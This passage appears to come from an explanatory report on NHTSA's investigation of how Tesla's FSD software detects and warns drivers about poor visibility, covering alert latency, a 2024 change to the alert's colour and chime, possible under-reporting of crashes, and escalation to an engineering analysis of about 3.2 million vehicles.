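Another question in the letter is how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. Standard detection measures don't include this delay. At 30 metres per second, a car needs about 65 metres to brake to a stop, so an alert one second before impact comes too late. A test that scored each camera frame separately could still count that alert as a success. For a gate like this, engineers need to measure how much time the driver has after the warning.

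According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency wants Tesla's reasons and any tests of the effect on drivers. It also asks about changes meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more cases of actual poor visibility. These requests don't establish that either change made the system less safe, but the agency does say that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known the software was impaired.

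Missing feedback makes the scale of the problem hard to judge. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In March, NHTSA (2026) moved the case to a more detailed phase, called an engineering analysis, and added six recent incidents that may be related.

That phase covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. The Digital Trends timeline, published on 20 October, shows no recall or defect finding from the visibility investigation.
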